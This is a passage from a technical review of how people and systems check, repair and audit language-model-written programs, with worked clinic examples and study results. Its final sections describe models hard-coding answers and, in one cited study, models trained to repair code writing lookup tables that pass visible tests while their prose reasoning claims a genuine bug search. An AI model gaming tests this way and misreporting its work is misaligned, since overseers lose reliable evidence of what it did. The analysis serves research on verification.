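| Inputs | Finds each number from the text in the program, and looks for values that nothing uses | All five numbers are right, but nothing uses `injections` or `doses_per_vial` |
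| Units | Works out the unit of each line | Correct: mL per day divided by mL per vial gives vials per day |
| Boundaries | Checks end dates, comparisons and rounding | Correct: 15 days, and vials round up |
| Assumptions | Looks for the words that justify each line | Rounding up every day means that staff open new vials each morning, which the text doesn't say |
| Constraints | Looks for the line that enforces each rule in the text | **No line enforces the rule against combining leftovers** |
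| Returned quantity | Compares the printed value with the question | Correct: vials for the whole period |

The last line divides the day's 18 mL by the vial size. This would be correct only if staff could combine what remains in two vials to make one injection. Replacing the line with `days * math.ceil(12 / doses_per_vial)` enforces the rule. Both versions print 30 for 12 injections a day, but they give different answers for 13. The clinic also has to say whether staff keep opened vials overnight.

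The reviewer checks inputs and units first because they are quick to check and a mistake in them can carry through the rest of the program. Next, the reviewer goes through the program looking for assumptions the model added to the text, then through the text looking for constraints the model left out. The returned quantity comes last because checking it requires knowing what each variable holds. A variable called `vials`, for example, could hold the number for a single day.

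This order seems to be untested as a whole, but older research on spreadsheets supports checking everything. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) recorded which cells 13 professionals and 34 students looked at while searching for errors. Those who inspected a larger share of the cells corrected more errors, though this may be because careful people both inspect more cells and correct more errors. A list also tells people what to look for. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use a spreadsheet agent. The participants were often unsure what to question, and all of them wanted a "second pair of eyes".

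### Reviewing chains that gave the right answer

Lyu and colleagues hired crowd workers to judge the chains of English sub-questions and code that Codex wrote with their method. The workers saw only chains that had led to correct answers, about 100 for each type of problem. At least three workers judged each chain, and its rating was decided by majority vote. They could mark a chain as fully correct, blame the English or the code, call the question flawed, or say they were confused.

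Reviewers needed experience with the programming language, except for StrategyQA, where they needed Scala because the recruitment site didn't list Datalog. The researchers judged the planning problems themselves because they had no way to find workers who knew the planning language. They removed reviewers who failed a check question, gave the same response repeatedly or finished in under three minutes.

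| Problems | Fully correct | Fault in the English | Fault in the code | Flawed question or confused | Agreement between reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 92.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.79 |
| Robot planning | 94.0% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0% | 0.95 |
| StrategyQA | 66.7% | 30.3% | 3.0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| Dates | 87.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 0% | 0.79 |
| Sports | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Family relationships | 88.0% | 6.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 0.68 |

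StrategyQA, dates and sports shared one set of 100 chains, and the percentages for the first two are consistent with 33 chains each. The 66.7% would then be 22 chains out of 33. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. Nearly all the faults that reviewers found in StrategyQA were in the English, such as wrong facts about the world, so reading the code contributed little.

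Lyu and colleagues inspected the "incorrect" marks and judged that the reviewers were wrong in 8.3% of cases for StrategyQA, 41.7% for date problems and 100% for family relationships. Some reviewers of date problems wrongly thought the code misused a Python library, and others objected that there was a better way to get the answer. The family stories were ambiguous because a child's grandmother may be the parent's mother or mother-in-law.

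The study doesn't show whether people can find the error behind a wrong answer, because every chain they reviewed had led to a right answer. It also reports how often reviewers rejected a sound chain, but not how often they approved a faulty one. Someone who approved every math chain without reading it would have agreed with the majority 92% of the time. About half of the math errors began in the English sub-questions. Lyu and colleagues expect that people who can't program could fix many wrong answers by editing these sub-questions, but they left that for later work.

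### Programmers looking for errors

Kaufman and Murali (2026) ran a more direct test in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with a description and an assertion about its result written by an OpenAI model. The participants had to decide whether each assertion was correct, and could assume the function was correct.

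Participants recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Programming experience made no measurable difference.

One function should return `True` if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. A simplified version of its faulty assertion is:

```python
assert not result or any(abs(a - b) < limit
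                         for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b)
```

The condition `a != b` keeps the program from comparing a number with itself, but it also skips two equal numbers in different places. For the list `[5, 5]`, the function correctly returns `True` and the assertion fails. Only 17.6% of the participants who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong. In a task about matching brackets, however, 82.4% recognized that the incorrect assertion was wrong, and only 18.2% recognized that the correct one was right.

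Suppose 10 out of 100 programs are wrong and reviewers judge them as accurately as people judged these assertions. They would approve about 67 correct programs and 5 faulty ones, so the error rate among approved programs would fall only from 10% to 7%. They would also reject 23 correct programs. Real programs could be easier or harder to judge than the assertions, but a single quick approval is weak evidence that a program is correct.

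Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. Four of the five easiest assertions let them compare individual conditions with the description, and everyone who saw those four did so at least once. Intuition was less reliable. Of the 12 judgments it played a part in, 7 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. When participants rejected an assertion, they often worked through an input that would make it fail, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. Looking for such an input before forming an opinion might catch more errors, just as trying 13 injections reveals the error in the vial program.

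### Code compared with prose

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared code with prose in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They gave each of 125 university students ten solutions to GSM8K problems, with a deliberate error in nine of the solutions. One group read plain prose. The others stepped through the same reasoning as prose, as simplified code or as a diagram, with a summary of the problem beside it and each quantity in its own colour.

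| Format | Correct verdicts | Found the faulty step | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive prose | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students gave significantly more correct verdicts with each of the three interactive formats than with plain prose, but the interactive formats didn't differ significantly from one another. Interactive code was less than two points ahead of interactive prose, so most of its advantage over plain prose probably comes from the layout and controls. The study didn't test plain code. The share of correct verdicts is also hard to interpret, because a student who marked all ten solutions wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. How often students found the faulty step is a better measure, and it gives the same ranking.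 No two formats differed significantly in the time students took.

In *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people judged sets of rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag. The researchers presented the rules as logical formulas, indented English text or a tree diagram. Participants had to say whether every plan that followed the rules would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could follow them. They were right 45% of the time, and the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, although they preferred the English.

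Participants did worst on rules that allowed a losing plan, where they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that they looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer who checked an optimization model this way would also miss under-constraint. Finding it requires looking for a bad plan that satisfies every constraint in the model, such as a vaccine order for three large packs when the supplier has only two. The thirteen participants who knew formal methods well were just as confident when they were wrong.

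Neither experiment shows that code is easier to check than prose. But code leaves less to check, because a reviewer of an executed program can ignore the arithmetic. Miscalculation was one of the nine kinds of error that Zhou and colleagues used, and an interpreter would have prevented it. A named variable also shows which quantity a later line uses, whereas "the remaining amount" in prose can refer to several. The reviewer can also change a number and rerun the program.

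But many people can't read code, and even students who can may find it harder to follow than other formats. Only 57% of those who used the code format gave its step-by-step display a neutral or positive rating, compared with 82% for interactive prose and 97% for the diagram. Code that runs without an error may also look more trustworthy than it is. Kaufman and Murali suggest that programmers may be inclined to accept what an AI system writes, although their results could also mean that confirming a correct statement is easier than finding a fault in a wrong one.

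### Explanations in plain language

People who can't read code could review an explanation in ordinary language instead. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested this with ten marketing and sales professionals, who read explanations of eight AI-written data analyses but never saw the code. The researchers corrected the explanations to describe the code accurately, warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to the three who did best.

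No flaw was obvious to every participant, and the whole group missed some that could have led to bad decisions. Participants noticed faulty steps more often than missing ones. Most of them overlooked that an analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays, although anyone in marketing knows about holidays. Participants also raised some false objections. One thought a model should have more test data than training data.

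In another task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed the error. In a second survey, 8 of 9 noticed it when the explanation had numbered steps, but only 4 of 9 did when each step also came with two alternative methods. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks. The groups were small, so these differences are only suggestive.

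In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, plain-language comments gave programmers no overall benefit, even when the comments were accurate. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to lower accuracy than exact comments did, and they raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for no comment. A reviewer should therefore read the code before its comments, or at least compare the two.

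### Intermediate values and live execution

Reviewers can also look at the values each line produces. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 programmers five AI-written solutions to each of two tasks. Eight used an editor that displayed each variable's value beside the code, and the other nine had to run the code and print values themselves.

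All six failures to judge the code correctly came from the nine participants without the live display. Three submitted a wrong program, and three ran out of time before reaching a judgment. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant for either task (*p* = 0.206), so the study is too small to establish whether the live display helps people judge code correctly.

The three wrong programs were meant to find the most common pair of letters in a text and break ties alphabetically, but they did not apply the rule about ties. One participant never ran the code. Two tried a single solution and overlooked a tie in its input, and one of them had relied on a comment stating that the order was alphabetical.

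Spreadsheet tools can show intermediate values to people who don't read formulas. *Co-audit* (2023) describes ColDeco, which splits a generated formula into extra columns, each with a partial result and a description. Sabouri and colleagues built an agent that stops after each important step so that the user can inspect or change it. They report that users in a 16-person study caught errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed.

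Someone still has to check the values. In the user study for *TableTalk* (2025), another spreadsheet assistant, participants did very little testing, and evaluators later found errors in the formulas. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) warns that AI can make the same error consistently. A reviewer comparing neighbouring cells would then see no inconsistency.

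Intermediate values are most useful to a reviewer who has already worked out what they should be. In the vial program that pools leftovers within each day, `12 * dose_ml / 10` gives 1.8 vials a day, which rounds up to the expected 2. But a vial holds only six full injections, so 12 injections should need exactly 2 vials before rounding. A reviewer who knows this can tell from the 1.8 that the program is counting leftover millilitres that staff can't use.

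## Repairing a wrong translation

A reviewer who sees 1.8 vials where there should be 2 knows which line to change. Systems that repair their own programs usually have less information. They run the program, pass any error message back to the language model and ask for a new version, up to a fixed number of times. *Opt-Verifier* notes that existing optimization systems debug only when the code raises an error. A consistent program for the wrong problem raises no error, so the loop ends and the system returns the wrong answer.

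Even when there is a message, it shows only that something must change. Suppose the clinic needs 50 doses of vaccine and the program requires exactly 50. No combination of packs of 20 and 8 adds up to 50, so the solver reports that no solution exists. Either of these repairs clears the report:

```python
m.Add(20 * large + 8 * small == 50)    # faulty: no solution
m.Add(20 * large + 8 * small >= 50)    # right: $280
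m.Add(20 * large + 8 * small == 48)    # wrong: $230, two doses short
```

### How many failures the loop can reach

Peran and colleagues write that returning error messages to the model addresses only the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors. They credit the figure to a survey by Xiao and colleagues, but the survey doesn't contain it. Its error rates are for faulty benchmark problems, not faulty programs.

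The range may come from OptiMUS, a 2024 system that writes and debugs optimization models. *OptiTree* (2025) quotes OptiMUS's error breakdown for ComplexOR, a small set of hard problems, as 62.5% incorrect modelling, and *Opt-Verifier* gives 12.6% for missing constraints. That leaves about 25% for coding errors, which is within the range.

The share of failures that come from coding errors depends on the model and the language, and it falls once a system has repaired its crashes, so no single figure is likely to hold generally. Coding errors made up 33.3%, 6.5% and 14.3% of OptiTree's failures on three test sets. Among Vaccarino and colleagues' constraint programs, which were generated in one attempt without repairs, 61% of the failures didn't run.

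*SemOPT* tested "self-reflection", in which a model reviews its last attempt and tries again. On IndustryOR, three rounds corrected 66.7% of the programs that had crashed or had no solution, and 21.4% of those that had run and given a wrong answer. In the main tests, reflection changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, by less than a point on four of seven test sets. Accuracy rose 7.2 points on IndustryOR and fell 1.8 points on ComplexLP and 5.5 on ComplexOR, where the drop amounts to one problem out of 18.

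### Compiler feedback and faithfulness

*Beyond Compilation* provides the clearest measurement of how error messages affect faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues translated 227 textbook statements into Lean. Each output is a mathematical statement with no answer to compute, so it is compiled rather than run. Their agent used GPT-5.2 with a specialized model that drafts translations, a search of Lean's library, and feedback from the compiler. It produced a statement that compiled in 87.2% of cases, and two model judges accepted 57.7% as faithful to the problem.

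They also ran the agent with every combination of the three tools. The table shows five of the eight.

| Tools | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Accepted share of those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 19.8% | 83% |
| Search | 48.0% | 35.2% | 73% |
| Compiler feedback | 89.4% | 55.9% | 63% |
| Search and feedback | 83.3% | 58.1% | 70% |
| All three | 87.2% | 57.7% | 66% |

Averaged over the settings of the other tools, feedback raised the compilation rate by 49.3 percentage points. Statements that the judges rejected accounted for 22.1 of those points, or 45%. Feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted statements when added alone, but it also made compiling a weaker sign of faithfulness.

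A translation can compile and still be wrong, as one rejected statement shows. The textbook claim is that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity matrix, so the Lean version is false.

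Longer repair usually did not fix the difficult cases. With feedback available, the judges accepted 82.9% of the results from runs of one or two steps and 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. This doesn't show that the extra steps caused the failures, because hard statements probably need more steps, but a long run is a good reason to distrust the result.

These results depend on the judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each graded statements from 0 to 10, and a statement was accepted only if both gave it at least 9. To test this rule, three people reviewed 59 results from a different system without seeing the grades. The rule matched the majority of the reviewers in 54 cases (91.5%, 95% confidence interval 81.6% to 96.3%). Reviewers upheld 44 of the 46 acceptances, but only four of the seven rejections of statements that had compiled.

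The judges are somewhat too strict. Three reviewers examined all 67 of the agent's statements that compiled but were rejected by the judges, and found 13 of them faithful. An expert agreed with 67 of 70 sampled acceptances. Correcting for both kinds of mistake raises the agent's estimated rate from 57.7% to about 61%, still far below 87.2%.

### Comparing each part with the text

To repair a misformalization, a system needs some signal about meaning that an interpreter or solver can't give. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *SAC-Opt*, get one by turning each part of an optimization program back into words. Their method works as follows:

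1. A language model lists the parameters, variables, constraints and objective in the problem text.
2. Fixed templates turn the parameters and variables into code. The model writes separate code for each constraint and for the objective.
3. The model describes each of these pieces of code in a sentence.
4. Another call compares that sentence with the one from step 1 and answers yes or no.
5. The model rewrites only the pieces that don't match, and steps 3 and 4 repeat, for at most five rounds.
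6. The system assembles the program and runs it, and uses error messages only if it fails.

Suppose the list for the vaccine problem includes "order no more than two large packs", and the code has the comparison backwards:

```python
m.Add(large >= 2)    # described as "order at least two large packs"
m.Add(large <= 2)    # the rewritten line
```

The faulty program runs and returns three large packs for $270. The two sentences don't match, so the model rewrites only this line.

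The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o on seven sets of problems and averaged the results over five runs. They compared it with seven other methods, including a plain prompt, two versions of OptiMUS and teams of models with different roles. They also tried a version of step 4 that uses less compute, which accepts two sentences if a small language model rates them as similar enough.

| Test set | Problems | Best other method | SAC-Opt, no correction | Similarity check | Yes/no check |
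|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 214 | 79.8% | 82.9% | 83.1% | 86.8% |
| IndustryOR | 42 | 54.3% | 50.5% | 52.9% | 63.8% |
| EasyLP | 545 | 94.4% | 86.6% | 89.8% | 96.5% |
| ComplexLP | 111 | 57.7% | 63.8% | 65.3% | 79.6% |
| NLP4LP | 178 | 89.8% | 90.1% | 89.6% | 94.0% |
| ReSocratic | 403 | 81.0% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| ComplexOR | 18 | 57.1% | 54.4% | 56.8% | 58.9% |
| Average | | 73.4% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 81.2% |

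The headline gain over the best other method is 7.7 points on average and 21.9 on ComplexLP, where the best other method was the plain prompt. Comparing results with and without correction better isolates the effect of the repair. Correction added 8.5 points on average and 15.8 on ComplexLP. Removing the final debugging step instead of correction lowered the score by 3.5 points. With a weaker model, Qwen2.5-72B, correction added 5.6 points.

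Almost all of the benefit depends on the quality of the comparison. The similarity check led to more corrections on every test set (4.6 per problem instead of 1.1 on NL4Opt), yet it added only 1.6 points on average. "At least two packs" and "at most two packs" are similar phrases, so such a check could miss important faults and prompt rewrites of correct lines.

Two features of the design limit what it can find. It compares against the list from step 1 rather than the problem text, so it can't check a rule that is missing from the list. The researchers found extraction errors in 8 of 171 problems from the three hardest sets, mostly in parameters and variables. Step 3 also shows the model the original sentence as a guide to style and length, a practice that lowered accuracy in Amster and colleagues' tests.

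### Searching over corrections

*SemOPT* searches over complete translations, because rewriting one constraint can't help if the whole approach is wrong. A second model scores how well each program fits the problem.

To train this reward model, the researchers collected several programs for each of 3,000 problems. They labelled a program good if it returned the known best value, and bad if it ran and returned another. They made more bad examples by damaging good programs, for instance by deleting a constraint, reversing an inequality or swapping "minimize" for "maximize". Training on 8,254 pairs then minimized

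−log σ(*R*good − *R*bad)

where *R* is the score of each program and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. The loss is small when the good program scores well above the bad one.

At run time, the language model writes one program. If the program crashes, the model sees the error message and revises it, for up to three rounds. If the reward model scores the program above 0.6, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system searches a tree with three levels. It chooses a modelling strategy, such as what the variables stand for, then writes the mathematics, then the code. It scores each finished program and gives each earlier choice the average score of the programs that came from it, so a strategy whose programs score badly gets fewer attempts.

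The tests used GPT-4.1 Nano and included ten competing methods. Most of these used the same model, but two used their own specially trained models. The table covers the three sets of complex problems.

| Method | IndustryOR | ComplexLP | ComplexOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 47.6% | 41.4% | 44.4% |
| Several programs, highest score chosen, no search | 52.4% | 50.5% | 44.4% |
| SAC-Opt | 57.1% | 74.8% | 55.6% |
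| SemOPT's search with an ordinary model as judge | 59.5% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Strongest competitor on each set | 59.5% | 80.2% | 63.0% |
| SemOPT | 64.3% | 82.9% | 66.7% |

*SemOPT* reports an average gain of 7.6 points over the strongest competitor. This figure matches the results when a problem counts as solved if any candidate program is right, which a user without the answer couldn't determine. When the system has to choose one program, as in the table, the average gain is 3.7 points. The search structure contributes more than the trained judge, which adds about 5 points over an ordinary judge.

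The reward model is far from reliable on its own. Given a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong program, it scored the right one higher 74% to 83% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with 60% to 70% for GPT-4.1 Nano. This is partly because of its training labels, which count a wrong program as good if it produces the right value and a damaged program as bad even if the damage made no difference.

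### When a repair breaks a correct program

Neither *SAC-Opt* nor *SemOPT* reports how many correct programs its repairs broke, and their accuracy figures combine helpful and harmful repairs. One result in *SemOPT* suggests that repairs can do harm. When the system searched on every problem instead of accepting high-scoring first attempts, accuracy on ComplexLP fell from 82.9% to 81.1%, a net loss of two problems, while the number of model calls doubled.

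*Beyond Compilation* counts the statements that became faithful and those that stopped being faithful when an agent was given another tool. Adding compiler feedback to an agent with no other tools made 90 statements faithful that had not been, and lost 8 of the 45 that had. Adding it to an agent that already had the other two tools gained 62 and lost 15. Adding search to an agent with feedback gained 30 and lost 25. These were separate runs, so some of the losses are ordinary variation between attempts, not damage from a repair. Lian and colleagues used perturbation tests to prompt repairs of existing programs, and those repairs broke far fewer programs than they fixed.

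Whether repair helps overall depends on how often the first program is wrong. Let *w* be the share of wrong programs, *h* the share of those that a check flags, and *f* the share of correct programs that it flags by mistake. If a repair fixes a flagged wrong program with probability *r* and breaks a flagged correct one with probability *b*, then

gain in accuracy = *whr* − (1 − *w*)*fb*

Suppose a check flags 90% of wrong programs and 10% of correct ones, and repair fixes half of the flagged wrong programs (*r* = 0.5) but breaks a fifth of the flagged correct ones (*b* = 0.2). If 30% of the programs are wrong before repair, repair raises accuracy by about 12 percentage points. If 1% are wrong, it lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. The gains and losses cancel when about 4% are wrong.

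Strong models may already be past the point where repair helps on textbook mathematics. Few of the judge's rejections of work by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 identified translation errors, so a loop that acted on them would have spent most of its effort on correctly translated statements. *OptArgus* tries to limit unnecessary repairs by instructing its final judge to drop a complaint if the current formulation is a plausible literal reading of the text.

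### Rewards in training

Training a model to write better translations can reduce the need for repair. *Solver-Informed RL* trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to write optimization programs, which a solver then ran. The model received rewards for using the right format, writing code that ran, and matching the known best value. A second stage added a bonus for advanced modelling techniques, but only if the answer was right. Training raised average accuracy on five test sets from 37.6% to 62.1%. Without the second stage, the model scored 7.1 points lower on the complex MAMO problems and 6 points lower on IndustryOR.

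A wrong program can receive all of these rewards. A vaccine-ordering program that omits the supplier's stock limit receives them whenever the limit doesn't affect the best order, and training then makes the model more likely to leave out such limits.

How often a wrong formulation still gives the right answer depends on the errors a model makes. *SemOPT* checked both answers and formulations on 100 problems. Its own programs matched the right value on 49, and people judged 47 of the formulations correct. For a Solver-Informed RL model, the figures were 38 and 36. So about one match in twenty came from a formulation judged wrong. The share could be higher for missing constraints, since 42% of Li and Hai's constraint deletions didn't change the optimal value.

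*Solver-Informed RL* reduces a related problem in its training data, whose "known" answers also come from a language model. It generates ten solutions per problem and scores each by how many of the others agree with it on four points: the final value, whether the goal is to minimize or maximize, the number of yes/no variables, and the number of other whole-number variables. With five solutions from the small Qwen model, the chosen answer's average accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 42.2% when voting on the value alone. On OptMATH, the hardest set for this model, accuracy was 13.0%, compared with 5.7%.

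A single reward for a whole answer also doesn't identify which choice was wrong. *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) points out that every token, or piece of text, in the answer receives the same credit or blame. If nine constraints are right and one is wrong, training discourages all ten. This matters because errors usually affect only part of an answer. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) used a model judge to examine 100 wrong answers from a small Qwen model and found that an average of 33% of the components were wrong.

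Two newer methods give feedback on parts of an answer. StepORLM, as described in *Beyond Verified Answers*, uses a model to assess intermediate steps, such as the choice of variables. *Beyond Verified Answers* proposes a method in which the language model rescores its own answer with access to extra information, and the feedback is applied only to selected parts of the optimization model. Step-level feedback should help with constraints that happen not to affect the final value, provided the assessor can recognize when one is missing.

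### Patch, translate afresh or ask

The choice of repair should follow from what the checks have found. The table gives a rule, with examples from the clinic.

| What the checks show | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One line contradicts a sentence, or a sentence has no line | `large >= 2` for "only two large packs left" | Patch that part |
| The variables can't express a rule | One total for all stock, when older vials must go first | Translate afresh |
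| Several parts are wrong, or a patch has failed twice | The program still pools leftovers after two rewrites | Translate afresh |
| The text supports two readings with different answers | Staff may or may not keep opened vials overnight | Ask a person |
| Fresh translations still disagree, and nobody can say why | Two programs order 30 and 33 vials | Ask a person |

Patching comes first because most wrong programs are largely right, and a patch puts fewer correct lines at risk than rewriting the whole program. It requires knowing where the fault is, and in Amrollahi and colleagues' work on legal rules, it worked best when the model could locate the error. After a patch, the system should repeat every check that the old program passed and keep the old version if the new one fails any of them.

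Patching the code can't fix a bad choice of variables. Of the 40 errors that remained after SemOPT's search, 9 came from the modelling strategy, 28 from the mathematics and only 3 from the code. Similarly, *OptiLoop* (2026) prescribes a code fix when parts of a program don't fit together, and a new formulation when the objective has the wrong sign or a constraint covers the wrong items.

A fresh translation should start from the problem text, without the failed program. In *OR-Space* (2026), agents given existing code reused its variable names and assumptions without checking that they fitted the new model. The limit of two failed patches is a judgement, not a measured threshold, but long runs did poorly in *Beyond Compilation*, which supports a low limit.

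The person needs to be asked about something the text leaves open and told how the answer would change the result. For the clinic, that means asking whether staff keep opened vials overnight and giving the order size in each case.

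## Using the program as a record of the model's reasoning

A clinic that follows a language model's advice may later have to explain to an auditor why it ordered 30 vials. A saved program records which calculation produced that number, and anyone can rerun it and get 30 again. Lyu and colleagues built their method, "Faithful Chain-of-Thought", around this idea. However, the program shows much less about why the model chose that calculation.

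### What execution guarantees

When a model reasons in prose, its answer doesn't have to follow from its reasoning. Lyu and colleagues show a chain of reasoning for a school math problem that ends with the answer 0, although no step mentions 0. In another chain, the model correctly finds that a hummingbird weighs much more than a pea, then gives an answer that doesn't follow from this. The model writes both the steps and the answer, so it may reach the answer in some other way and write the steps to justify it.

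In this method, the model writes only a program, and a deterministic solver, which always returns the same result for the same program, derives the answer from the program alone. The program must therefore be what produced the answer. This also means that correcting the program affects the answer, whereas a model that answers again after someone fixes a step in its prose reasoning may still be wrong. For example, changing `17 - 3` to `17 - 3 + 1` in the vial program changes the result from 28 to 30.

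Lyu and colleagues concede that the guarantee covers only the execution step. How the model gets from the question to the program is "still opaque", and a faithful explanation may explain a wrong answer. The guarantee therefore also applies to the program that treats 10 mL as ten doses and prints 18.

The value of the guarantee depends on how much of the reasoning happens in the program. One of their sample questions is whether a pear would sink in water. The model first states the densities of a pear and water in prose, then copies them into the program as facts, and the solver compares them. The answer depends almost entirely on densities that the model supplied before the solver ran. Far more of the reasoning happens in the program when it searches thousands of possible timetables.

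### Solving the problem before writing the program

Current reasoning models write a long prose trace before they write a program. One objection to treating the program as a record of the model's reasoning is that the model may reach its answer in the trace and then write code to match it.

In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models try to solve a problem themselves when told to leave the solving to the program. They gave three open models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B) four kinds of problems: finding a meeting time, planning a round of meetings in different places, solving logic-grid puzzles and stacking blocks. Of the 2,000 traces, 85% contained some attempt to solve the problem, and 77% reached a complete answer.

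Most programs then recomputed the answer. A language-model judge classified the 1,791 programs that ran according to how much they took from the trace. Its labels matched reference labels for 57 of 60 programs. The last column below covers only cases where the trace had reached a wrong answer.

| How the program got its answer | Programs | Right although the trace was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Printed the answer from the trace | 47 | 0 of 19 |
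| Computed it, with some decisions copied from the trace | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Searched, but in an order chosen to find the trace's answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Searched independently | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

About 9% of the programs therefore took something from the trace. The independent programs could still repeat its errors, and 37 of the 84 printed the same wrong answer as the trace. The judge may have missed some copying, but a model that misreads a problem in its trace will probably also misread it in its code.

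The reply to this objection is that a program can justify an answer the model already knew, just as a proof can be valid even if its author guessed the theorem first. If each line of the program follows from the problem text, a reviewer can rely on it regardless of what the model was thinking when it wrote the code. However, this argument supports using the program as evidence for the answer, not as a record of how the model found it.

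Replacing the values in a problem with placeholders can also stop the model from solving it early. Amonkar and colleagues did this and gave the real values only to the finished program. This removed 97% of the solving from the traces without lowering accuracy, while stronger warnings in the prompt removed only about a quarter. Placeholders won't suit every problem, because a model sometimes needs the numbers to decide which calculation applies. In Davis's problem about the stone cube, for example, the formula depends on whether the water covers the cube.

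### Hard-coded answers

A second objection is that a program may hard-code its answer. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) shows a case in which DeepSeek-R1 worked out a travel plan in its reasoning and then copied the whole plan into the program. The code contained no constraints or search, so nobody could use it to check the plan, even if the plan was right.

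A constant is harder to notice when the lines around it look like real work:

```python
def vials(per_day, vial_ml=10):
    injections = 15 * per_day
    doses_per_vial = math.floor(vial_ml / 1.5)
    return 30                # injections / doses_per_vial

vials(12)                    # 30
vials(13)                    # 30, but 195 injections need 33 vials
```

Rerunning the program with 13 injections a day exposes the constant, because the answer should change and doesn't. If only part of the calculation is hard-coded, the result depends on which input changes:

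```python
def vials(per_day, vial_ml=10):
    return math.ceil(15 * per_day / 6)    # the model worked out the 6 in prose

vials(13)                    # 33, correct
vials(12, vial_ml=20)        # 30, but 14 vials of 20 mL are enough
```

A thorough test therefore changes every input in turn. It should also use values that the model hasn't seen, because a program can list the right answers for cases the model has seen. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained small Gemma models to repair faulty code and rewarded them for passing tests that they could read. The models learned to write lookup tables of the expected outputs, and they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, their prose reasoning almost never mentioned the tables and instead described a genuine search for the bug, so an auditor would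 have learned more from the code.

The rate of hard-coding varies greatly with the model and the task. In Amonkar and colleagues' experiment, 47 of the programs that ran (2.6%) only printed the trace's answer. Forty of them came from GPT-OSS-120B's 100 attempts at meeting-planning problems in Python, and the other seven came from the remaining 1,900 attempts.

Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, sorted the programs of five older models into six classes. They call one class "No Logic", for programs that return a result without computing it. In one example, the only working is this line:

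```python
x = 6  # lcm of 3 and 2
```

On the harder school problems in ASDiv, 16% of the programs written by StarCoder2, an open coding model, were in this class. The researchers also tested three of the models on MATH500, whose problems go up to competition level. No Logic programs and programs that try every possible answer were about twice as common there as on ASDiv.

The study calls both of these classes "ungrounded" because neither uses a mathematical rule. They are very different as records, though, because a program that tries every value does compute its answer, even if it is slow. Such programs made up most of the ungrounded share for GPT-4 (20 of 26 percentage points) and Llama 3.1 (26 of 43). The No Logic rates may be too low, because the automatic classifier missed about a third of No Logic programs in a labelled sample.

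### Comments that describe something else

A third objection is that a comment can describe a calculation that the code doesn't perform.

In Lyu and colleagues' method, a comment before each step names the earlier steps it depends on. Software can check this part of the comment by testing whether the code uses exactly those values. They report that between 1.0% and 8.9% of the generated solutions to math problems broke at least one of their consistency rules. Enforcing all the rules lowered accuracy by up to 5.9 percentage points, so many of the rejected programs probably gave right answers.

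The comments also affected accuracy more on some tasks than on others. When Lyu and colleagues removed all comments from the sample programs, Codex's accuracy on school math barely changed, from 72.3% to 72.8%. On family relationships, where the programs use an unfamiliar notation, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 9.3%. A comment may therefore help a model write the code even if it doesn't describe the code accurately.

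In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models, with at most four layers, to explain code and state a checkable fact about it. The stated facts were correct, but the fluent explanations described unrelated algorithms. GPT-2, a larger model from 2019, failed in the same way. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the results show that such an extreme mismatch can happen, but not how common it is today.

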